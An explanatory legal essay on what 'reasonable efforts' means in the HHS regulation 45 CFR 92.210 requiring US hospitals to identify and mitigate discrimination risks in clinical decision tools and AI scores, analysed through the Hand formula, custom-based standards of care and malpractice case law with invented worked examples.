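# What "reasonable efforts" should mean in duties to audit AI decision tools

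## What the duty to audit says and where it came from

Many hospitals in the United States use risk scores that they did not build. For example, a hospital might buy a score from a software company that ranks patients by how likely they are to become seriously ill in the next year. Nurses then offer extra help to those ranked near the top. The hospital has not seen the data behind the score and may not know every input. If the score ranks Black patients or disabled patients too low, they miss the extra help, quite possibly without anyone on the staff noticing. The hospital has to decide how much checking it owes these patients.

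Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed regulations under it, and the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them. One of these regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, covers decision tools, which are the formulas, flowcharts, scores and AI models that help someone decide how to treat a patient. Since 1 May 2025, it has required hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify certain tools among those they use and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Reasonable efforts are the steps a careful organisation would take, without any guarantee of the result, but HHS did not specify those steps.

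The word "audit" does not appear in 92.210, but a hospital can hardly find or reduce a risk without some kind of audit, meaning a planned check of a tool's inputs, its outputs and how its errors fall on different groups. The regulation does not specify how large that audit has to be.

### The three paragraphs of 92.210

AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the regulation in full in its entry *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210*. Paragraph (a) bans covered entities from using decision tools in a way that discriminates by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and it does not mention effort. "Covered entity" is the legal term for a hospital, clinician, insurer or other body that Section 1557 binds.

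Paragraph (b) creates an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools in use whose inputs measure one of the six characteristics. An inventory on the day of purchase will not satisfy this duty permanently, because vendors update their products and departments adopt new ones without telling anybody. For each tool identified under (b), paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from its use. A hospital that never looks for these tools breaches (b), even though it has identified none to which (c) would apply.

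Because of the word "measure", (b) covers a score that uses a patient's recorded race but not one that uses past medical spending, even though spending can be a proxy, or stand-in, for health need and can carry group differences with it. In the preamble to the final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), HHS reasoned that there are too many possible indirect measures for covered entities to identify them all. It added that Section 1557 still prohibits discrimination by proxy, and urged caution with tools known to rely on such measures. The spending-based score therefore falls under (a) but not (b) or (c), so the hospital has no express duty to search for the problem but may still be held responsible for it.

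The ban in (a) applied from 5 July 2024. HHS gave covered entities 300 days from that date to comply with (b) and (c). McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) puts that deadline at 1 May 2025. The regulation is still in force as of December 2026. In June, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that a court ruling against other parts of the 2024 rule left the rest in force, and no later amendment to 92.210 has been found.

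### Which organisations and which tools

The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines a covered entity as any recipient of federal financial assistance, HHS itself, or a body set up under the Affordable Care Act, such as the exchanges where people buy insurance. Assistance includes grants, loans, subsidies and contracts of insurance, so the definition covers hospitals, doctors' practices, pharmacies, nursing homes, health insurers and State Medicaid programmes. Assistance also includes Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) notes. An employer that provides health benefits to its own staff is not covered.

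Small organisations get no exemption, although HHS accepts that their size and resources affect what is reasonable. A software company that sells a score has duties under 92.210 only if it is itself a covered entity. The liability of a hospital that uses the score does not depend on whether the seller is liable.

The official name for a decision tool is "patient care decision support tool", and the definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. HHS's examples range from calculators and equations to medical software and AI. They include tools insurers use to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance or whether it is medically necessary, so a program that judges whether a patient still needs rehabilitation is covered. Software for billing, fraud detection, patient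 scheduling, staffing or stock control is excluded if it is unrelated to clinical decisions that affect care. In the same document, HHS asked for comments on whether to extend 92.210 to billing, scheduling and similar tools, and mentioned research suggesting that scheduling software can leave poorer patients with rushed appointments.

### Why a kidney formula counts

The same duty applies to a paper flowchart and a machine-learning model. Some commenters on the draft wanted HHS to cover only flowcharts and clinical algorithms, while others wanted every form of AI included. HHS covered all of these, and two of its main illustrations involve no AI. One is the flowchart that hospitals follow in an emergency when they cannot treat everyone. Such a chart may screen out disabled people if it scores their likely response to treatment without assessing them individually, or without allowing for the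 extra time some of them need to respond. OCR had investigated charts like this during the COVID-19 pandemic, and six States rewrote theirs.

The other illustration is a race adjustment, a term in a clinical score that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is a score of kidney function that laboratories calculate from a blood test, age and sex. The test measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a high level usually means weak kidneys and a low score. Researchers had associated being Black with higher creatinine, so older versions of the eGFR equation raised Black patients' scores to compensate. In an invented example, a white patient and a Black patient have the same test result, age and sex, and both score 18 before the equation adds 20 per cent to the Black patient's score. If specialist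 care requires a score of 20 or below, the white patient qualifies, but the Black patient now scores 21.6 and has to wait until their kidneys get worse.

The eGFR race adjustment involves no machine learning. It is a single multiplication, which laboratory software can repeat for every patient who has the test. If HHS had limited the duty to AI, it would have left out the example it understood best. In practice, equations and AI models differ in how hard they are to inspect. Anyone can read the race term in a published equation, but a hospital may have to ask the vendor what goes into a commercial model, which affects how much work (b) requires. The two categories also overlap, because an AI model may take the eGFR as an input and carry over whatever is built into it.

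### From the 2022 proposal to the 2024 rule

The provision, as HHS first published it on 4 August 2022, simply banned discrimination through the use of "clinical algorithms" in decision-making. It contained no duty to identify tools or mitigate risk, and no standard of effort. HHS asked the public whether it should name AI explicitly and whether it should spell out what covered entities had to do.

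The proposal drew 85,280 comments, about 70,000 of them copies of form letters. Some commenters on this provision objected that hospitals and doctors do not design most of the tools they use and often cannot know how they work. They argued that auditing every algorithm was infeasible, that the ban would make covered entities police their suppliers, and that it was unfair to hold anyone liable for a discriminatory output they knew nothing about. Others wanted HHS to go further and make mitigation compulsory. They suggested written policies, staff training, warnings to patients about suspect tools, requests to developers for an assessment of the inputs, and annual reports to OCR.

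HHS responded to both camps by keeping the ban as paragraph (a), with the new, wider name for the tools, and adding paragraphs (b) and (c), with their duties of reasonable effort and the 300 days' grace. It praised many of the specific measures as good practice but required none of them, saying that a general duty of reasonable efforts struck "the right balance" between the risk of discrimination and the burden on covered entities. It also did not adopt a safe harbour requested by one commenter, which would have protected from liability anyone who used a tool as its developer intended. Commenters who had asked for clarity still had to interpret "reasonable efforts". The preamble offers some guidance on the phrase, and OCR added more in a letter of January 2025.

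### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from a standard, whose content someone works out afterwards by judging what happened. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The Section 1557 regulations contain both. Two of their rules require a covered entity with fifteen or more employees to appoint a coordinator to oversee compliance and to keep its records of discrimination grievances for at least three years. A manager can easily check whether the entity has met these requirements. "Reasonable efforts" is a standard, and compliance with it is harder to check because OCR will assess each allegation case by case.

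There are decent reasons to prefer a standard here. Rule writers have to foresee the situations a rule will govern, and in 2024 nobody could list the decision tools hospitals would use a few years later. A fixed list of tests would also be too demanding for a practice with two doctors or too lax for a university hospital. HHS expects a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer to do more searching than a small provider with neither, and a standard allows for that difference without separate requirements for each size of provider.

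The drawback of a standard is uncertainty, which falls first on the covered entity. Our invented hospital must choose its checks now and will learn whether they were enough only if OCR investigates. A cautious hospital may overspend, while a less cautious one may do very little and hope that no one complains. A regulator can reduce that uncertainty over time by publishing guidance and deciding cases, and with enough of both, a standard starts to work much like a rule.

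### Effort and result

Paragraphs (b) and (c) impose the kind of duty a surgeon owes a patient. A surgeon who operates carefully has done what the law requires, even if the operation fails. A builder who promises a watertight roof, by contrast, is in breach if it leaks, however careful the work was. HHS acknowledged that it is not always possible to remove discriminatory bias from a tool completely, and that these tools are useful in the meantime.

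A hospital that examines its risk score sensibly and changes how it uses the score has complied with (b) and (c), even if it still misses a harm. Having tools that turn out to be harmless does not make a hospital compliant if it checked nothing.

Paragraph (a) is harder to classify. It is worded as a duty of result, because it prohibits discrimination itself. HHS declined to impose strict liability (liability without fault), yet in the same reply it told covered entities to take the actions needed to ensure that their use of a tool "does not result in discrimination". These two statements are in tension. How much (a) requires depends on whether discrimination has to be intentional, and that is a dispute about enforcement. A hospital would be unwise to assume that good work under (b) and (c) is enough to comply with (a).

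### The tool and its use

An audit can examine the tool itself, including its inputs, its arithmetic and its accuracy for different groups. Or it can examine how one hospital uses the tool, such as which patients get a score, where the staff set the cut-off, and how often a nurse overrides the result. Paragraphs (b) and (c) both concern the use of tools, which matters because the same tool can do more harm in one hospital than in another. If two hospitals have the same flawed score, the one where the score alone decides who gets help will do more harm than the one where nurses treat it as a prompt and telephone anyone they are worried about.

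HHS made a similar point about medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration tries to keep bias out of devices before they reach the market, but using an approved device in hospitals can introduce bias afterwards. At a professional association's request, OCR agreed to consider whether an employer had pressed its clinicians to follow a tool's recommendations against their own judgement, which inspecting the software would not reveal.

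Information about the tool itself mostly has to come from its developer. Separate HHS regulations require developers of certified health software to make details of a tool's design and data available to users, and HHS expected those disclosures to complement 92.210. By January 2026 the responsible office had proposed to revise that requirement, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Section 92.210 does not require a hospital to obtain the developer's datasets, but the hospital should consult public sources or question the developer if it has reason to believe that a tool measures one of the six characteristics, or if it "knows or should know" that the tool could result in discrimination.

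### The link to negligence

That last phrase is familiar from negligence, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant care, as a hospital does its patients. Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires in the circumstances. Causation means that the breach caused the harm, and damage means that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. A patient whom the invented risk score ranked too low would have to prove that a careful hospital would have checked the score, that the check would have exposed the error, and that the missing help led to an injury.

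Neither causation nor damage appears in paragraphs (b) and (c) of 92.210, and HHS plans compliance reviews as well as investigations of complaints, so a hospital can break these duties before any patient is harmed. The duties resemble negligence law in their test for breach, which is what a careful organisation would have done with the knowledge and resources it had. Courts have used that test in negligence cases for well over a century, but the duties in (b) and (c) have applied only since May 2025.

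## Weighing the cost of an audit against the harm it could prevent

The best-known version of that test comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, a tug's crew badly adjusted the mooring lines of a barge in New York harbour. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and should bear part of the loss.

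Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand used the formula, without putting figures into it, to explain why earlier decisions about absent attendants had gone both ways. P and L rise when a storm threatens or when tugs are constantly moving barges about. Against that, an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a harbour that busy, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether custom should settle the question for nights.

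An audit is useful in much the same way as that attendant. The court accepted that he could not have prevented the collision, but he would have seen the leak and called for help.

### One precaution at a time

Courts and economists apply the formula to each further precaution rather than to a defendant's total spending, because a claimant usually has to name something specific that the defendant failed to do. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) explains this with a hypothetical railway. Each year its trains have a 50 per cent chance of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops, so the expected loss is $100,000. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 and cut the chance to 30 per cent, saving $40,000 on average, so the railway is negligent if it doesn't install them. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire, but negligence law does not require it because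 it would cost $200,000 to save $100,000.

P must therefore mean the reduction in risk that the precaution would bring, which depends on what other people have already done. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives the example of an accident that has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost $1,000. The injurer could prevent it by spending $60, which is less than the expected loss of $100. But if the victim has already spent $40 and halved the risk, the injurer's $60 would prevent only $50 of expected loss, so not spending it is no longer negligent.

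### A worked example

All the figures for hospitals from here on are invented. A hospital uses a risk score on 10,000 patients a year, and an audit of the score would cost $40,000. There is a 5 per cent chance that the score has a hidden defect, which would cause $20,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, or $2 million in all. The expected loss is therefore $100,000. The audit would find 80 per cent of such defects, so if the hospital fixes whatever it finds, the audit would prevent $80,000 of harm on average. That is twice what the audit costs, so reasonable efforts require it.

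Suppose that another $25,000 would raise the detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent. This second stage would save only another $10,000, so the hospital can stop after the first, even though the two stages together would cost $65,000 and save $90,000.

The benefit of a hospital's audit also depends on what the vendor has done. If the vendor has already run an equally good audit and repaired what it found, the chance of a defect falls to 1 per cent, and the hospital's own audit would save at most $16,000. The hospital's duty is less clear if the vendor should have done this but did not. Feldman and Kim distinguish a test that takes the other party's actual behaviour as given from one that assumes the other party behaved efficiently. Economists mostly use the second, but Feldman and Kim argue that Hand must have used the first. Under the first test, the hospital has to audit because the vendor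 did not. That test fits 92.210 better, since a hospital's liability under 92.210 does not depend on the seller's.

If a hospital uses the same score on 500 patients and a defect would harm five of them, the expected saving falls to $4,000, but the audit still costs $40,000. Thirty such hospitals sharing one audit would each pay about $1,333.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital alone | Small hospital sharing with 29 others |
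|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients harmed by a defect | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected saving | $80,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $40,000 | $40,000 | about $1,333 |
| Is the audit due? | Yes | No | Yes |

A patient at either hospital has the same chance of harm, one in 2,000. The small hospital's patients go unprotected only because an audit costs the same however many people it protects. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, quotes an example of what this can lead to. A factory could stop its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output the pollution does $110 of harm, so the factory owes nothing. At high output the harm rises to $130, and the factory must raise the smokestack. The factory makes more money by staying small and leaving the neighbours with the $110 of harm. A hospital group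 could get a similar result on paper by treating each of its twenty clinics as a separate user of the score, so it matters a good deal whose patients are counted together.

Sharing works here because the defect is in the score itself, so one audit can find it for every hospital using the same version. A shared audit would not reveal a badly chosen cut-off at one hospital. If each hospital also needed a local check costing $2,000, the total of $3,333 would still be below the saving, but a $3,000 check would push it above. The time spent organising the group also counts towards B. Still, with these figures any group of more than ten hospitals is large enough. Asking the vendor or neighbouring hospitals whether a shared audit exists takes little effort, so a small hospital that cannot justify its own audit would find a failure to ask hard to defend.

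### When nobody fixes the defect

The $80,000 saving depends on the hospital fixing every defect the audit finds. If it fixes only half, the saving drops to $40,000, which is no more than the audit costs, so the audit is no longer required. A small hospital in the shared scheme only has to act on more than a third of the findings for its $1,333 to be worth paying. Repairs also cost money, but the audit has only a 4 per cent chance of finding anything to repair. A $500,000 repair therefore adds $20,000 to the average cost, and the large hospital's audit would still be required.

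It makes sense to judge the audit and the repair together. In Pandya's second version of the railway example, neither spark arresters nor a water tank is worth its cost alone, but together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500. An audit without a repair is even worse value than either device alone, because it prevents no harm.

Taken literally, this would let a hospital argue that it has no duty to run audits because it never acts on them. That argument should fail, because the standard is what a careful hospital would do with the findings, and paragraph (c) separately requires reasonable efforts to mitigate. A hospital has a better excuse if its vendor refuses to change the software, but only if the hospital also cannot change how it uses the score.

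A hospital may not pay for an audit even when one is due. Weil notes that a self-interested defendant will spend $900 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000 to someone else only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be held liable. Our large hospital would pay for its audit only if it expected to pay for more than half of the harm. Patients seldom learn that a score ranked them too low, so the threat of negligence claims is probably too weak to make hospitals audit. That is a good reason for a duty that OCR can enforce before anyone proves an injury.

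### Not knowing the probability

The 5 per cent probability in the example is the figure a real hospital is least likely to have. Hand himself wrote in a 1949 opinion that probability might in theory be estimated from statistics, but that the statistics were never available (quoted in Keating, 2015, *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*). He thought the formula was useful, if at all, for showing which of the three factors decided a case.

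The difficulty is worse with audits, because the hospital would need an audit to find out whether the tool has a defect. A hospital that has never looked can always say it had no reason to expect one. However, it does not need to know the exact chance of a defect. The large hospital's audit pays for itself if that chance is above 2.5 per cent, so the hospital only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

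If an organisation cannot tell how likely a defect is, a cheap first check may be worth paying for. Suppose there is a one in four chance that its score is of a risky type, with an 8 per cent chance of a defect, and that otherwise the chance of a defect is 0.4 per cent. The average is 2.3 per cent, just under the 2.5 per cent at which a full audit would cover its cost, so a full audit is not due. But for $5,000 someone could read the vendor's documents, check the inputs and establish which type the score is. If it is risky, a $40,000 audit would prevent an expected $128,000 of harm, a net gain of $88,000. A one in four chance of that gain is worth $22,000, well above the $5,000 cost of the check.

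The test of weighing cost against harm has to apply to the decision whether to look for problems, as well as to the full audit. If a court or regulator considered only what a hospital already knew, a hospital could reduce its duty by asking fewer questions.

### Harms that are hard to price

The value of L is no easier to settle. At $20,000 a patient, the large hospital's audit is required, but at $10,000 or less it is not. There may be decent evidence on the cost of treating kidney disease late, but it is much less clear how much to add for the wrong done to a patient who waited longer because of their race. In a 1940 opinion, also quoted by Keating, Hand said that deciding what care is due always involves a "choice between incommensurables", which is why the law leaves it to a jury.

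Harms without a price may count for too little. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), Judge Richard Posner applied the formula and refused to hold a hotel liable after an intruder came through an unlocked door and assaulted a guest. In an alternative dissent, *Ch. 14 McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc., 826 F.2d 1554 (7th Cir. 1987)*, Brenner Johnson (2020) argues that courts often undervalue the loss of personal autonomy in sexual violence.

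B can also be too low if it leaves out harm that the precaution does to others. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver who could spare pedestrians $500 of risk by slowing down, at a cost of $50. The usual formula requires the driver to slow down. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay would deprive their patients of $480 worth of care, so slowing down would cost $530 in total to prevent $500 of risk. Similarly, a hospital that switches off a score during an audit may delay help for patients whom the score was ranking correctly, and B should include the harm from that delay.

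### Who pays and who is harmed

The usual formula compares total cost with total expected harm, regardless of who bears them. In the 1970s Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto cars would cost a total of $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million of harm. The jury still found Ford negligent. Atiq (2026) argues in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* that the verdict makes sense if one compares individuals first. His method compares the burden on the person who would bear the most with the expected loss of the person who has the most to lose, and considers totals only if such comparisons are roughly even.

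This could by itself change the result for the small hospital. Suppose the possible defect affects only patients with a certain disability, and would harm five of the hospital's ten such patients. Each of the ten has an expected loss of $500, and an audit would remove $400 of it. If the hospital spreads the $40,000 across all 500 patients, each pays $80. Atiq's comparison then favours the audit, although its total cost and benefit have not changed. If the hospital were instead a practice whose two owners would each pay $20,000, the comparison would weigh against the audit.

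Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, a largely admiring review, raises two problems. A single extremely vulnerable person could justify very expensive precautions, and small costs add up across many precautions. The second problem is difficult for hospitals, because at $80 per patient for each tool, auditing 40 tools would cost each patient $3,200. Atiq replied that the method can tolerate more inequality between individuals when the total cost is high, and he agreed that it probably needs further limits.

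### Reasonableness as what people owe each other

Other writers reject the economic view that reasonable care is whatever minimises the total cost of accidents and precautions. That view comes mainly from Posner, who set it out in 1972 and later developed it with William Landes. Its main rival draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are free and equal, and that nobody may use another person merely as a means. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), traces the Kantian view through the work of Ernest Weinrib, Richard Wright and Arthur Ripstein. On this view, it is unreasonable to expose others to a significant risk they have not accepted, and the cost of avoiding the risk matters little, or for Weinrib hardly at all. Keating asks what precautions we owe each other, and Zipursky, in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, defends a related idea of "moderation and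 mutuality".

Lord Reid, a British judge, came close to this position in *Bolton v. Stone*, a case Weil discusses in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside her home. Reid would not consider how hard it was to make the ground safer, and said nobody should play cricket there if it created a substantial risk. He ruled against the woman only because he thought the risk was extremely small. Under this approach, a hospital could not use the price of an audit as an excuse for skipping it. It might argue that a one in 2,000 chance of harm is too small to matter, but the ten disabled patients in the last example each face a chance of one in 40. If the hospital could not afford to check the score, it would have to stop using it on them.

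Critics of the formula also say that courts hardly use it. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counted 150 citations of *Carroll Towing* in US courts between 1947 and July 2002, only one of them by the Supreme Court. Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions but, according to Wright, never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, found that appellate courts typically interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits, but juries usually hear only about a "reasonable person", with no definition.

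Landes and Posner answered that Hand had only spelled out what courts were already doing. Weil, who has his own economic objections to the formula, agrees that courts can seldom put numbers on it but sees it as the ideal that vaguer tests approximate. After all, a reasonable person would not spend more to avoid a risk to themselves than the harm they expected from it. Keating keeps the formula without the economics. He values it because it lets a court ask whether a whole industry's habits are justified, and he thinks it lists the right factors without fixing their weights.

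Experimental evidence partly supports both sides. Jaeger had 1,046 people judge simple negligence cases that stated, in plain language, the cost of a precaution (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Participants were harsher on defendants when B was less than P times L, as the formula predicts. But they were also harsher when the risk was greater, especially when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. They did this even when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

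Nothing in 92.210 requires OCR to use Hand's formula, but HHS did speak of balancing the risk of discrimination against the burden on covered entities, and it allows for their size, so costs clearly count under paragraphs (b) and (c). Paragraph (a), however, protects each patient from discrimination and does not mention effort, which is closer to the rights-based view. A hospital that relies on cost to justify a small audit should therefore work out the risk for each group of patients separately, because the total risk can be modest even when the risk to a few of them is serious.

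## When common professional practice sets the standard of care

Few hospitals have the figures needed to weigh the cost of an audit against the harm it could prevent, but they can much more easily find out what other hospitals do. If hardly any audit their risk scores, a hospital may argue that a careful hospital would not do so either. Lawyers call what most members of a trade or profession do "custom". In ordinary negligence cases, custom is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. But for most of the twentieth century, US courts treated custom as the standard of care itself in medical malpractice cases, which concern negligence by doctors and other health professionals.

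### The tugs without working radios

Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of the ordinary rule in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York, passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter, and at least three of their captains had heard a forecast by radio. The masters of the two tugs caught in the gale heard no forecast because their radios did not work. The radios were the masters' own, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

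In *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y. 1931), the trial judge relied on custom to hold a tug owner liable for not supplying radios. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had them, which the judge considered an almost universal practice. On appeal, Judge Hand found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with sets. He still held the owner liable because a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of some dangers. He wrote that custom could not settle the matter because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

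That famous passage went further than the case needed. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand could simply say that the careful owners were right and the rest "too slack". The two judges also disagreed about the custom, on much the same evidence, because one counted the radios on board and the other counted those the owners had supplied. A similar disagreement could arise over audits if few hospitals have an audit policy but many have an analyst who checks the scores on their own initiative.

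### Why courts deferred to doctors

US doctors were originally subject to the same rule as everyone else. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes how they gained the privilege of setting their own standard as their social status rose in the twentieth century. Courts mainly reasoned that jurors without medical training should not condemn a treatment that most doctors used, and that doctors could be trusted to put patients ahead of money. A 2017 Wisconsin ruling even accepted that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

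Peters, who advised on the new restatement of malpractice law, finds both reasons weak. Doctors who own a laboratory order far more tests than other doctors, which suggests that money influences custom. Custom can also lag far behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood glucose reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests a year. Studies comparing jury verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers show that any bias jurors have favours doctors. Patients won only about half of the cases the reviewers thought they should win, and 10 to 20 per cent of those the reviewers thought they should lose.

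Custom is also hard to prove, because expert witnesses seldom know what proportion of doctors would have done what the defendant did. One doctor-lawyer has suggested that proving it would take a national survey. Many courts that officially follow custom therefore let experts say that the care was not "acceptable" without asking how common that care was.

### The glaucoma test in Helling v. Carey

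The best-known case in which a court refused to defer to doctors is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington. Barbara Helling first consulted her ophthalmologists in 1959. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32, and by then glaucoma had destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. About one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease, compared with 2 or 3 per cent of older people.

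The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court held that they had been negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and fairly inexpensive, and it could have saved her sight. The court quoted Hand's opinion about the tugs and decided that some precautions are so imperative that doctors are not excused for omitting them even if their whole profession does the same.

The court did not calculate what testing everybody would cost. At a hypothetical $10 a test, finding one case among 25,000 people would cost $250,000, not counting follow-up of false alarms. Perhaps a young woman's sight is worth that, but that is harder to decide than whether it is worth $10. Three of the judges agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. They preferred to describe the doctors' liability as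 close to strict.

Washington's legislature then passed a statute on the standard of care, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule had survived it. *Helling* has had little influence elsewhere. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) reports that the American Law Institute's commentary describes the decision as "roundly criticized" and anomalous.

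### The English test

Unlike a rule based on what most doctors do, English law also protects doctors who follow a respectable minority practice. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and the staff had not held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) traces the idea through more than a century of earlier cases.

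The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court may reject a body of professional opinion if it is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible", in the words quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when his breathing failed, and he suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. A nurse had called a doctor, who did not come. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The judges expected that courts would rarely reject professional opinion in this way, and Patrick's family lost.

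Tan (2024) notes in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* that the UK Supreme Court stopped applying *Bolam* to a doctor's duty to advise patients in 2015. But the same court held in 2023 that *Bolam*, as limited by *Bolitho*, still applies to deciding which treatments count as reasonable alternatives, according to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023).

If a court applied these tests to audits, a hospital could skip an audit as long as a responsible body of experts thought it unnecessary. Under *Bolitho*, the patient could argue that the experts' opinion had no logical basis. An example would be the opinion that a score needs no check because its vendor has never reported a problem, when the vendor has never looked for one.

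### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes "restatements" that summarise judge-made law and sometimes modernise it. They do not bind courts, but courts often cite them. In May 2024 the institute's members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Under section 5, medical care is reasonable if similar providers in similar circumstances would regard it as competent. The circumstances include the state of medical knowledge and the resources available where the provider works.

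Under this definition, a doctor cannot win simply by proving that most doctors do the same. The patient's expert can answer that doctors themselves regard the practice as out of date. Peters reports that an early draft still presumed that custom set the standard, and that patients' lawyers objected fiercely. The drafters removed the presumption in January 2024, but their commentary still describes prevailing practices as "usually" competent.

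The medical profession keeps a good deal of control over its standard of care. Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, argues that the rule from the tug case should not apply fully to doctors. Hall, one of the restatement's three drafters, maintains that the standard is what other professionals regard as competent, and that a jury may not substitute its own view. Barbara Helling would probably lose under section 5, because the experts on both sides accepted the practice that led to the loss of her sight.

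How much this changes depends on how many states already use a reasonable care standard, and counts differ. Peters found in 2000 that about 40 per cent of states used the language of reasonable care rather than custom. Stewart and Peck (2025) state in *A Bridge Too Far*, their critique of the restatement, that the model jury instructions of every US jurisdiction now adopt a reasonable provider standard. But their list includes New Jersey, where the model instruction, as Healthcare Perspectives Blog quotes it, refers to the skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician", which sounds much more like custom.

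Courts have said little about the restatement so far. Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported opinion examining it by March 2025, and Hall noted in February 2026 that the final text was still unpublished. The ALI Adviser reports that the US Supreme Court cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026, but that case concerned free speech and a Colorado law on therapy for minors. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), published in a medical journal, presented the restatement as a move towards a more patient-centred idea of reasonable care. Lawyers who represent patients have been less pleased, mainly because of how section 6 treats guidelines.

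### How a guideline enters a trial

A guideline usually records a professional consensus, a position that the profession's recognised bodies have adopted, whether or not most members follow it. Custom can differ widely from consensus. Peters cites studies in which nearly half of doctors did not follow clinical guidelines. Some laboratories also kept the race adjustment in the eGFR after specialist bodies recommended dropping it. A doctor or hospital may therefore follow custom and ignore the consensus, or the reverse.

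A lawyer cannot simply hand a guideline to the jury, because it is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. Its authors are not there to answer questions. Under the federal rule that Stewart and Peck quote, which has an equivalent in every state, a lawyer may read the relevant passage aloud on two conditions. An expert witness must rely on the guideline or face questions about it, and either an expert or the judge must accept it as a reliable authority. The jury still does not receive the document as an exhibit.

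Once the jury has heard it, the guideline may help one side more than the other. In Hall's example, a doctor follows a national task force's recommendation that women at ordinary risk have a mammogram every two years. Twenty months after her last scan, a patient learns that she has advanced breast cancer, and her expert testifies that she should have had a scan every year. Under section 6, the guideline alone can be enough evidence for a jury to find that the doctor met the standard of care, so the doctor does not need an expert to rebut the patient's on that point.

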